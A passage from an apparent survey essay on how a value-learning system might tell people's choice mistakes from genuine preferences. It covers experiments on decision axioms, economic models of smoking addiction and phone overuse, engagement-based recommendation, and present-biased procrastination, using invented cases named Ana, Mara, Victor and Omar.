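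In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation, and found that people went on violating independence. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the study had only 29 subjects, whose choices were hypothetical. In Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, people read arguments for both sides of an Allais problem before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, although most of them chose as expected utility theory requires. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson similarly found that people's choices often contradicted their own ratings of 20 rules. People's opinion of a principle is therefore a poor guide to whether they follow it, so an experiment has to record both their opinions and their choices.

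### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people a financial reason to say which principles they wanted to follow. They tested transitivity, independence and four others:

- Dominance: if one lottery offers at least as good a chance as another of reaching every sum of money, choose it.
- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B.
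- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a prize with the same probability, replacing that prize in both does not change which is better. The Allais choices break this rule.
- Consistency: someone who picks A over B once always does.

The experiment had three stages, and 110 people took part, most of them undergraduates.

1. For each principle, they decided whether a rule should choose for them or whether they would choose for themselves. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries paying up to $30. The list also included six "control axioms", each the reverse of a real one (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A), and six meaningless rules.
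2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked to provoke violations.
3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw both on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

People selected the real axioms as rules they wanted to follow about 85 percent of the time, and the controls about 10 percent. Those who selected an axiom were not more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

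In the 468 conflicts with real axioms, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 47 percent of the time, dropped the axiom 13 percent of the time, and left the conflict unresolved 37 percent of the time. With the control axioms, they dropped the axiom (35 percent) more often than they changed their choices to fit it (20 percent). Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half the violations by people who wanted to follow an axiom were mistakes. Some of the unresolved conflicts may reflect fatigue, because in a version that gave people more conflicts to review, they left 33 percent unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

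An online version with 500 people, which tested only independence, gives more reason for doubt. People changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse also in 31 percent. They also took a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their lottery choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 against 17 percent), while those who scored above average did both about equally often (27 against 30 percent). If people revised because they understood the axiom better, one would expect the more reflective group to favour it more.

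### Reasons for and against

An abstract rule doesn't show why anyone would want to break it. In studies from 2024 and 2025, the economists Humphrey and Kruse instead gave people arguments about the particular choices they had just made, then let them revise those choices. Herweg and colleagues report that participants often kept the choices that violated the axiom and considered them reasonable in the circumstances. Independence violations persisted even after people read Savage's case for the axiom.

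Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used hypothetical retirement investments rather than abstract rules or arguments. They asked 596 Cornell students to make the choices, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. The researchers broke independence down into six simpler axioms, each requiring the same choice under two descriptions. For example, one screen might show a gamble as two successive 50 percent chances, and another as a single 25 percent chance. Students who chose differently under the two descriptions saw both answers and said whether the difference made sense.

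By the end of the second visit, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and intransitive cycles from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. When Benjamin and colleagues showed students pairs of answers, the students reconciled 46 percent of the conflicting pairs but made only 1.9 percent of the consistent pairs inconsistent, so they were not just changing answers because someone had asked.

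But the procedure pushed students towards consistency in other ways. The screen told them that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the researchers later regretted using the word "but". To resolve a cycle, students could only rank the options or decline to rank them, and any ranking is transitive.

The students' reasons for revising are also ambiguous. When they revised, they said 46 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as endorsing the axiom, but the second reason suggests that the procedure may have created some preferences instead of uncovering them. The students' first answers matched across the two visits 68.1 percent of the time, and their final answers 72.2 percent. Reconsideration made the students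 much more consistent within a visit, but only slightly more likely to reach the same answers weeks apart.

Reconsideration did not reduce violations of one axiom, which requires people to make the same later choice whether or not they first had to turn down a safe option. The violation rate was 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. For some people, having given up a safe option may be a lasting reason to choose differently.

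### The 2026 results

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data one axiom at a time, using methods that account for repeated choices by the same person. They confirmed that people prefer each real axiom to its reverse. But people were reliably more likely to correct violations of the real axiom than violations of its reverse for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

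They then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. This time 78 percent selected the axiom and 51 percent selected its reverse. People who broke a rule they had selected changed their choices to follow it 21 percent of the time for the axiom and 7 percent for its reverse. The difference is statistically clear, but even for this relatively well-supported axiom, people either dropped the rule or left the violation uncorrected in about four cases out of five.

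Their negative results vary in strength. People in the original experiment corrected 79 percent of consistency violations, the highest rate for any axiom. The comparison with the reverse of consistency failed because so few people had selected the reverse that there were only seven conflicts. For independence, the larger online sample also showed no difference, which is better evidence that people don't see violations as mistakes.

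Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complex axioms, even when someone points them out. They also suggest that people who violate independence reject the axiom. A value learner would need to distinguish these cases, because someone who missed an error may welcome help, while someone who disagrees with the axiom has no error to correct.

Herweg and colleagues changed the design by leaving out the control axioms, calling the rules "choice assistants", and letting everyone review all their choices, including people who had never selected the axiom. Their main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four axioms. They classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both selecting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither.

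About 25 percent of the 948 combinations of person and axiom were violations that fitted one of these definitions, and about 70 percent of those violations were intentional. About 45 percent of participants fitted a single description overall, and the rest were unclassified. Of those who fitted one, 24 percent never broke an axiom, 24 percent broke one by mistake, and 52 percent broke at least one intentionally (about 11, 11 and 23 percent of all participants).

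The table compares the original laboratory experiment with the one in Bonn. The last column counts only people who had selected the axiom at the start.

| Axiom | Original: choices changed to fit the axiom | Original: choices changed to fit its reverse | Bonn: intentional share of clear violations | Bonn: same, initial selectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 14% | Not tested | Not tested |
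| Transitivity | 66% | 0% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 79% | 43% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 25% | 91% | 63% |
| Independence | 34% | 24% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dominance | 29% | 44% | 45% | 13% |

### Why the experiments disagree

Absurd control axioms may make the real ones look better. In the original experiment, 82 percent of people selected branch independence, but only 40 percent did in the Bonn experiment. Benjamin and colleagues add that the controls give people no good reason to reject an axiom, since the reverse of an axiom appeals to almost nobody. This criticism is plausible, but the Bonn experiment also changed the wording and the pictures, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the controls mattered.

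Another suspect is how the lotteries look on the screen. Consider one of the Bonn choices:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 dominates lottery 2 because both give a 20 percent chance of €30, but lottery 1 has a 38 percent chance of paying nothing, compared with 42 percent for lottery 2. But the last column shows that lottery 1 could pay nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting their choice therefore has a reason to choose lottery 2.

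Herweg and colleagues tested this explanation by giving another 112 people a plain list of each lottery's prizes and probabilities, without showing which prizes coincide. Nobody violated dominance, but most violations of the other three axioms still counted as intentional by the same definition (83 percent for transitivity, 71 percent for consistency and 86 percent for branch independence). The display therefore affects whether people violate dominance but doesn't explain why so many violations of the other axioms counted as intentional.

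The measured share of intentional violations depends on whose violations are counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck examined only people who had selected an axiom and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in a similar way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. A learner has no information about whether a new user accepts the axiom, so it should start from the results for all participants.

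However, the Bonn definition of an intentional violation is too broad. It includes anyone who declined the rule at the start and then changed nothing, while those who accepted the rule and changed nothing are classed as unclear. As Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge, a person may decline the rule only because she would rather choose for herself. In 29 percent of the intentional cases, people dropped the rule during the review, which is better evidence of a considered rejection. The rest had already declined it and may simply have clicked through the review.

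Consistency shows the problem most clearly. On the plain list, the problems that tested it were identical, yet 27 percent of people answered them differently at least once. They can't have been responding to a difference in possible regret, because there was none on the screen. Many may have been indifferent, and under expected utility theory an indifferent person can choose either way.

### Other tests for choices that could be better

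Researchers can also look for errors without asking people about axioms. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner with the person's information and aims, but perfect powers of calculation, would have chosen differently. Every mistake is improvable, but an efficient mental shortcut can be improvable without being a mistake, because the definition treats the effort of thinking as an obstacle to remove.

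They compared three tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people. One pattern they studied was the common ratio effect, a violation of independence related to the Allais choices. For example, someone might prefer a sure $23 to an 80 percent chance of $30, but prefer a 16 percent chance of $30 to a 20 percent chance of $23. The second pair divides every chance in the first by five. The effect is the drop in the share of safer choices from the first kind of pair to the second.

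- **Understanding.** People filled in the prizes and probabilities of each option. The effect was 15 percentage points among choices with correct answers and 8 points among the others, so misunderstanding does not seem to cause it.
- **Confidence.** People rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The effect was 19 points among choices rated 50 or higher and reversed to −15 points among the rest. By this test, the people who don't show the effect are the ones making errors.
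- **Pattern matching.** People made similar-looking choices with no risk, where one option simply paid more once they had done the arithmetic. Their errors produced a similar effect of 14 points, compared with 17 points in the risky choices. This suggests that the effect is an error in both.

The three tests therefore give conflicting results for the same behaviour. Bernheim and colleagues found serious problems with two of them. When they asked 600 other people why they lacked full confidence, the most important reason implied a possibly poor decision for only 22 percent of the risky choices. For half of the risky choices, the most important reason was that the chosen option was risky. In the pattern-matching test, many people had mistaken the riskless choices for risky ones, and the resemblance largely disappeared among those who had not.

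The test of understanding is the most reliable of the three, but it missed about a quarter of the objectively wrong answers in the riskless choices. A learner can use it to set aside choices that people misread, though a choice that passes may still be unsound.

### What a learner can infer about each axiom

When someone violates dominance, a learner can usually presume a mistake. Dominance was the most popular axiom in both laboratory experiments, and few of those who selected it in Bonn later rejected it. The learner should still show the lotteries in more than one way, because the plain list prevented violations in Bonn, but Herweg and colleagues think it encouraged them with the lotteries in the original experiment. If someone still picks the dominated lottery after seeing the different displays, and explains that she wants to avoid regret, the learner has no basis for calling her choice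 a mistake.

Violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives can also be presumed to be mistakes, though less strongly. If someone switches between two flats when a third is added to the options, she may well want to correct one of her choices. But people online seldom wanted to, so the learner should ask her before acting. Asking also lets the learner find out which choice to discard as evidence, which it can't work out from the axiom alone.

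Whether people see their violations of transitivity as mistakes depends largely on the options. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three sets of lotteries in the original experiment, one option was clearly better than the others, so cycles were probably due to inattention. The Bonn lotteries were harder to compare. A learner can treat a cycle as a slip when one option is plainly best. When the options are close, it can ask the person to rank them but should accept a refusal, since the person may not have a ranking.

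Ana's choices change from evening to evening, which comes closest to violating the consistency axiom. People in the original experiment usually corrected such reversals, but they faced the same lotteries again within an hour, whereas Ana is more tired on some evenings than others. Before a learner counts any of her choices as mistakes, it should find out whether she sees a difference between the evenings or is indifferent between the options.

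A learner should not treat violations of independence or branch independence as mistakes by default. Most people in Bonn declined branch independence, online participants corrected violations of independence no more often than violations of its reverse, and people who understood the lotteries showed the common ratio effect more strongly. The learner should therefore keep Allais choices as evidence of how a person feels about risk. The best contrary evidence is that Cornell students accepted most of the simpler axioms that make up independence. A learner could present these axioms to a person one at a time. If she accepted them all, she might want to revise her choices. If she rejected one, that would show where she disagrees with expected utility theory.

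## Addiction under the rival standards

Mara, another invented case, smokes every day and says she wants to quit. About once a year she stops for a few days and then starts again. She resembles the daily smoker Evans and colleagues described. Each cigarette also makes her want the next one more, so anyone applying a standard has to judge how she became a smoker as well as why she remains one.

### Choosing to become addicted

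In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even strong addictions are usually rational. In their model, a person's utility depends on how much she smokes now, c, and on a stock S left over from past smoking. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate c − δS, where δ is how fast the effects of past smoking wear off. She knows all this and plans her smoking to maximize her discounted lifetime utility.

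With a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes her worse off, but it also increases what she gains from smoking rather than abstaining. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. This happens when

(σ + 2δ)m > h.

Here σ is how heavily she discounts the future, m is how much each unit of stock adds to the value of smoking a little more, and h is how much each unit adds to the harm done by the next. People who care less about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

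Some invented numbers show how a person could choose this with open eyes. The table gives the value of a year to Mara.

| | She smokes this year | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't smoke last year | 4 | 0 |
| She smoked last year | −1 | −6 |

Suppose each year counts for 75 percent as much as the year before it. Starting to smoke and never stopping is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so she starts. A year later, continuing is worth −4 and quitting is worth −6, so she continues, as she planned. If each year counted for 90 percent as much as the one before, she would never start. If she already smoked, she would quit at once, because quitting would be worth −6 and continuing −10. Becker and Murphy similarly conclude that rational people end strong addictions abruptly, accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain.

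"A Theory of Rational Addiction" compares smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. On this view, the smoker's claim means that she will quit when she finds a way to make the long-term benefits of quitting sufficiently larger than the short-term losses. In the first example, a cough that lowered the value of a smoking year from −1 to −2 would be enough to make her quit. Failed attempts are also consistent with this view, since she may have to try several methods before she finds one that suits her.

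A learner that adopts Becker and Murphy's account would not override any of Mara's choices to smoke. But they say they use a weak concept of rationality, which allows a person to discount the future so heavily that she ignores it. The same smoker would be mistaken under the undiscounted standard of Evans and colleagues, because losing 6 once is better than losing 1 every year for decades. The two standards differ on whether her impatience is one of her values.

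### Always quitting next year

In 2001 the economists Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, kept Becker and Murphy's stock of past smoking but gave the smoker a present bias β, an extra weight below 1 on everything later than now. Suppose that β is 0.5 for Mara and that each year otherwise counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. Her options as a smoker are then worth:

- −6 if she quits now
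- −1 − 0.5 × 9 = −5.5 if she never quits
- −1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = −3.7 if she quits next year

She therefore plans to quit next year. If she is naive about her present bias, she makes the same plan every year and never carries it out. She smokes just as much as the consistent smoker who discounts at 75 percent, but she means what she says about quitting. A learner that uses her long-run plans as the standard sets β to 1, calculates that quitting is worth −6 and continuing −10, and counts every further year of smoking as a mistake.

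Gruber and Köszegi cite signs that real smokers are like this. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy can reply that these people were experimenting. But the average smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months, and Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that anyone learns so slowly.

Young smokers also predict their own behaviour badly. Of the American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent of that group had quit by then. Among the seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who expected to continue.

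These forecasts fit naive present bias, but they also fit a false belief about how hard it is to quit, which has different implications. Suppose Mara has no present bias and each year counts for 82 percent as much as the one before. With accurate beliefs she would never start, because a lifetime of smoking would be worth −0.6. But if she expects withdrawal to be worth −1, she plans to smoke for a year and stop, which seems to be worth 3.2. When she discovers that withdrawal makes quitting worth −6, she keeps smoking, because continuing is worth about −5.6. Only her first year of smoking was a mistake, so a learner that began observing her as an adult would find nothing to correct, although she could truthfully say that she wished she had never started.

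### Cues and the hot mode

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premises that addicts often use a substance by mistake, that experience sensitizes people to cues that trigger this mistaken use, and that addicts understand the problem and try to manage it.

*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an earlier version of the theory, describes a cold and a hot mode of thinking. In the cold mode, Mara considers all her options and their consequences, including the chance that a cigarette now will make her more vulnerable later. A cue such as the smell of smoke can put her into the hot mode, in which she smokes regardless of her preferences because her attention has narrowed to the cigarette. The more she has smoked, the more likely a cue is to trigger the hot mode.

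Of the three theories, only this one can explain why addicts sometimes describe what they are doing as a mistake while they are doing it, without having learned anything new. A present-biased smoker, by contrast, regrets yesterday's cigarette and plans to refuse tomorrow's, but thinks today's is worth having. Bernheim and Rangel also point out that reminding a recovering addict of consequences she already knows can prevent a relapse. American soldiers addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, plausibly because they had left the cues behind.

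A learner that adopts this standard ignores the hot-mode cigarettes when inferring what Mara values. It counts the cold-mode ones, since she may also enjoy smoking when she is thinking clearly. But it has to tell the two apart, and it can't do that from how often she smokes alone. If h is the probability that she is in the hot mode and q is the probability that she smokes in the cold mode, she smokes on a share h + (1 − h)q of occasions. If that share is 80 percent, every cigarette could be a mistake (h = 0.8, q = 0) or none could be (h = 0, q = 0.8).

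Observing Mara in different settings can help the learner. Suppose she smokes on only 20 percent of occasions when she stays with her sister, who doesn't smoke. If cues only trigger the hot mode, q is at most 0.2, so h is at least 0.75 at home. But Bernheim and Rangel accept that cues also affect what people prefer. Mara may enjoy a cigarette more with other smokers, as many people enjoy wine more with dinner. In that case, the difference in how often she smokes in the two houses would overstate her mistakes, and the learner would need a further assumption to estimate by how much.

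### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish wanting a drug, which is the process that drives someone to take it, from liking it, which is the pleasure of having taken it. Bernheim and Rangel use this distinction to explain why heavy users keep taking drugs they enjoy less and less.

Most addictive drugs strongly affect the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system. Rats that could stimulate this system by pressing a lever did so 5,000 to 10,000 times in an hour and ignored food and water. Later experiments cast doubt on researchers' initial interpretation that the rats were feeling intense pleasure. Rats with impaired dopamine transmission still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes, and dopamine surges came before an expected reward instead of during it. Robinson and Berridge concluded that repeated drug use sensitizes the systems behind wanting,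 which are separate from those behind pleasure.

If this is right about smoking, the strength of Mara's urge to smoke is a poor measure of what she gets from it, and a learner that infers utilities from her choices measures something close to wanting. The evidence against Becker and Murphy is that wanting can increase when neither pleasure nor relief does. Falling pleasure alone is weaker evidence, because their smoker also enjoys cigarettes less as her stock of past consumption grows and still has a good reason to smoke, to avoid withdrawal.

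Measuring liking instead would not settle what Mara values. People value many things they don't enjoy at the time, such as training for a marathon, and a smoker might dislike the taste of her cigarettes but value the breaks with her colleagues. Using pleasure as the standard would be another normative assumption. The distinction still gives the learner a reason to ask about Mara's experience instead of counting her cigarettes.

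### Tax rises and smokers' happiness

Economists have tried to choose between these accounts by looking at how smokers respond to a coming price rise. A smoker who ignores the future should not react until the price changes, while one who plans ahead should cut down early, because smoking now will make her want more cigarettes when they cost more.

Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found this pattern in annual American data in 1994. Gruber and Köszegi doubted it because legislators had passed only 8 of 160 state tax changes at least a year before they took effect, and because the result reversed when the two economists allowed for separate trends in each state. They looked instead at the months after a state passed a tax but before it took effect, using birth certificates, which recorded how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell as soon as a state had passed the tax. A tax increase that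 would raise the price by 10 percent cut smoking by nearly 2 percent before it took effect.

Sales moved the other way because people stocked up. In California, sales jumped from 6.7 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.7 in December, before a 25-cent rise in January 1989. A learner that concluded from these purchases that people suddenly liked cigarettes more would be badly wrong.

The early fall in consumption suggests that smokers, at least women giving birth, consider the future. But present-biased smokers also plan ahead, and Gruber and Köszegi could not use these data to distinguish their model from Becker and Murphy's. Yet the two models imply very different taxes. If smokers are consistent over time, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that even a modest present bias raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

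Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, looked at how smokers felt. A tax can only make a time-consistent smoker worse off, because if she wanted to smoke less she could do so without paying it. It can help a smoker who knows that she is present-biased, since it makes her future self smoke less. A present-biased smoker who doesn't know that she is would expect the tax to make her worse off. According to Gruber and Mullainathan, a tax also only hurts a smoker in the hot mode, because she smokes whatever the price.

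They compared happiness surveys from the United States (1973 to 1998) and Canada (1985 to 1998) with changes in state and provincial cigarette taxes. Because taxes affect who smokes, they used people's backgrounds to predict how likely each person was to smoke, then tested whether tax rises changed likely smokers' happiness relative to everyone else's. In both countries, likely smokers became less unhappy when taxes rose. In the United States, each extra cent of tax reduced the share of predicted smokers who were unhappy by about 0.16 percentage points.

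This is the most direct evidence against rational addiction, but the effect is suspiciously large. It implies that a 50-cent tax would raise a likely smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest, and that cutting smoking by 60 percent would end unhappiness among American smokers. Something else may have improved the lives of the kinds of people who smoke, although the result held after controlling for unemployment, other taxes and state trends. A consistent smoker could also report more happiness some years after a tax pushed her to quit, even if the withdrawal was not worth it to her. Gruber and Mullainathan rejected this explanation as inconsistent with their findings.

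### Experiments with phones

An experimenter can control the price of phone use more easily than the price of cigarettes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of web browsers and five social media and video apps, including Facebook and YouTube. They paid some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits that they mostly could not undo immediately.

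The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. The paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while therefore made people want them less, as Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption would imply.

But people hardly cut down in advance, although they knew about the payments three weeks ahead. Someone who planned for habits would have started at once. Their early response was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for such a planner, and may have been zero. They had correctly forecast that the payments would have a lasting effect, so they understood the habit but did not act on it. This failure to act is hard to reconcile with rational addiction, and better information would not fix it.

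The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, although nobody paid people to set them. Allcott and colleagues cautiously assumed that the limits removed all self-control problems; if any remained, the true effect would be larger. After using their model to account for how habit would magnify the effect in the long run, they estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent of the total.

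In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants volunteered in 2020, during the pandemic and before short videos became so popular, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. The 31 percent figure is therefore a rough guide to current use.

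The 31 percent figure also depends on a standard. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more now than one would have chosen in advance, so the figure measures how far people depart from their earlier plans. Someone who doubts that those plans should take priority can accept all the experiment's results and still deny that anyone made a mistake. The effects on well-being modestly support following the plans. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by improving concentration, with no clear effect on happiness or anxiety.

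### Engagement read as preference

Platforms usually choose what to show people by predicting what will keep them watching. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued in 2022 that this approach can fail even if a platform cares only about its users' welfare, because the platform infers what users want from what they do. In their model, an impulsive system and a reflective system share control of each user. The impulsive system sometimes keeps the user watching regardless of what the reflective system would choose.

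A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Someone opens an app to watch one video, which is worth 5 to her, and each further video is worth −1 because of the time she loses. After every video, the impulsive system keeps her watching with probability p. Otherwise the reflective system takes over and she closes the app.

| p | Average videos per session | Value of the session to her |
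|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

A platform that raised p from 0.5 to 0.8 would see longer sessions and conclude that it was serving her better. At 0.9, deleting the app would be better by the standards of her reflective system, so she would delete it and engagement would drop from a peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their model can produce such a sudden departure after a long rise in use.

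Longer sessions are sometimes a good sign, since Ana might stay longer if the platform found videos that she valued more on reflection. Whether engagement tracks welfare depends on which features of the videos keep people watching, and viewing time alone doesn't show that. Ana's video evenings are ambiguous in the same way, since she stood by some and disavowed others.

Allcott and colleagues note in their brief that a US court decision in March 2026 held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But they also warn that overuse doesn't show that social media harms its users overall, since people can use something too much and still get a great deal from it. A system learning a user's values may therefore need to treat the last hour of use as a mistake, but not the first.

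### What each standard overrides

The standards disagree about which of Mara's choices to discard as evidence of what she values, or to reinterpret as effects of a bias.

| Standard | Mara's mistakes |
|---|---|
| Consistent planner | None |
| Noisy chooser | The few days each year when she stops |
| Informed chooser | Any cigarette she would have refused with accurate beliefs, perhaps only the early ones |
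| Patient planner | Every cigarette, if quitting is worth the withdrawal without extra weight on the present |
| Cold-mode chooser | The cigarettes that she smokes only because of a cue |
| Resource-rational chooser | Those that a better use of her limited thought would have prevented |
| Mara on reflection | Those she takes back |

The noisy chooser gives the oddest result, because a learner that assumes random noise treats Mara's attempts to quit as the mistakes. The verdict under the resource-rational standard is the least certain. Lighting a cigarette without thinking saves effort, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that such shortcuts often work well. But they say the shortcuts evolved for a world without modern drugs, and Mara has had years to think about her smoking.

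Most of these verdicts leave out whether the addict endorses his craving, which is the difference between Frankfurt's two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. The willing addict has the same craving but is pleased with it, and he would try to restore it if it began to fade. If a willing addict named Victor smoked as much as Mara and responded to the same cues, their smoking records would look the same.

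The cold-mode standard can treat them differently. A learner would still ignore Victor's choices to smoke when a cue has captured his attention, but his calmer choices also favour smoking, so its estimate of his values would hardly change. Under the patient standard, he may still count as mistaken if he discounts the future heavily. That seems wrong if he knows the risks and has considered them. An article from the Cato Institute objects that policymakers, who mostly don't smoke, tend to regard any decision to smoke as a mistake, and a machine's designers could easily do the same.

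Victor's approval isn't good evidence if it is just another effect of his craving, as the approval of Carlsmith's brainwashed fanatic is an effect of the brainwashing. A learner could ask Victor when he isn't craving, perhaps after a week in hospital, and make sure he knows the risks and how hard it would be to quit later. If he still approves, the learner has no mistake to correct and, as far as his own interests go, should leave him alone. If he approves only when he is craving, his approval should count for little.

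Mara's wish to quit needs the same check. She may say she wants to quit because her doctor expects her to, or mean only that she would quit if it were easy. If she still wants to stop when nobody is pressing her, and calls smoking a mistake even while she is doing it, there is good reason for the learner to give her stated wish more weight than her record of smoking.

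## Procrastination under the rival standards

Omar, another invented case, has an expense claim to file. The tedium of filling in the form is worth −6 to him on the day he does it, and the money, worth 10, arrives the day after. The claim has no deadline. Every evening he intends to file it the next day, and months later he still hasn't. The form stays the same from day to day, whereas Mara's smoking changes how much she wants the next cigarette.

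### The present-bias model

Economists usually explain this kind of delay with Laibson's present-bias model, which dates from 1997. On day t, a person maximizes

u<sub>t</sub> + β(δu<sub>t+1</sub> + δ²u<sub>t+2</sub> + …).

Here u<sub>t</sub> is how good day t is for him, and δ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each further day of waiting. The extra weight β applies equally to every day after today, so it has no effect on a choice between two future days. A β below 1 favours whatever is pleasant today.

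Suppose β is 0.5 for Omar and δ is 1. Filing today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, never filing is worth 0, and filing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2. He therefore plans to file tomorrow. The next day he faces the same numbers, so if he is naive and expects to keep to his plan, he delays every day. A sophisticated Omar would not file either, since −1 is worse than 0, but he would foresee this and welcome something that forced him to file tomorrow.

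Self-knowledge helps more when the task is unavoidable. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) studied people who must do something exactly once. They found that when the cost comes first, a small present bias can severely harm only the naive. Suppose Omar has to file within a month, β is 0.9, and the form becomes 5 percent more tedious each day. Filing tomorrow always seems less tedious to him than filing today, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. A naive Omar who waits 30 days ends up with a form 4.3 times as tedious. A sophisticated Omar knows he can't rely on himself to act tomorrow. Waiting three days would feel worse than filing now (0.9 × 1.05³ = 1.04), so he never waits more than two.

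When the reward comes before the cost, only sophisticated people can suffer severe harm, because they expect to give in later and so see less reason to hold out now.

The evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) had people do a tedious task on one of three dates. Those they classified as sophisticated did it significantly later than those they classified as naive. Either the model is incomplete or their new measure of sophistication doesn't work well.

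Under the patient standard, which ignores β, filing is worth 4 to Omar on any day, so he loses nothing by delaying one day if he files the next. He loses the 4 only by never filing. A learner can therefore call the whole pattern a mistake, but it has no basis for picking out a particular evening when he went wrong.

### The same delay under other standards

Now suppose the employer accepts claims for 20 working days, and Omar files on the last one. Present bias can explain this if missing the deadline would bring a reprimand worth −4 the next day, because on the last day he would value filing at −1 and missing the deadline at −2.

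A learner that assumes random noise and treats each day as a separate choice counts 19 choices to wait and one to file. At a precision of 1, it infers that waiting is better by ln 19, or about 2.9, and that filing was the mistake. A machine that acted on this inference would never file his claims.

He may also have been waiting for a quiet day. Suppose he has no present bias, and filing the form is a burden of 6 on most days but only 1 on the one day in ten when a meeting is cancelled. Waiting for such a day makes sense because he can still gain 4 by filing at the deadline. About one time in seven, no quiet day comes in the first 19 days, and he files on the last day without having made a mistake.

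False beliefs may also explain the delay. *People may put off work after forgetting how demanding it will be* (Salvador, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people received unwelcome information about a task. Those who got no reminder of it were more likely to expect the task to be easier later on, and people with more optimistic expectations did less work early. If Omar has let himself forget how long the form is, a reminder might get him started, whereas someone with present bias could know its exact length and still delay.

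A resource-rational chooser, who makes the best use of limited thought, can save effort by delaying. If the effort of working out when to file is equivalent to losing 1 unit of value, it is worthwhile for a claim that gains Omar 4 units but not for one that gains him 0.5. Leaving forms for small claims until a reminder arrives would then be an efficient habit. But saving effort is a weak justification for Omar's delay, because he thinks about the form every evening and so saves no thought by leaving it.

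### What completion times can't reveal

More records of when Omar files would not settle which account is right. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove that an observer cannot infer anything about how present-biased someone is from completion times without making assumptions about how the task's payoff varies.

The idea is easiest to see with two days left and a form that Omar has to file by the second. The tedium varies from day to day, with an average of 6:

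- If he has no present bias, filing today beats waiting when today's tedium is below 6. If the tedium is 4 or 8 with equal probability, he files on the first day half the time.
- If β is 0.5, filing today beats waiting only when today's tedium is below 3. If the tedium is 2 or 10 with equal probability, he again files on the first day half the time.

An observer who can't see how tedious the form is on a given day can't tell these two men apart.

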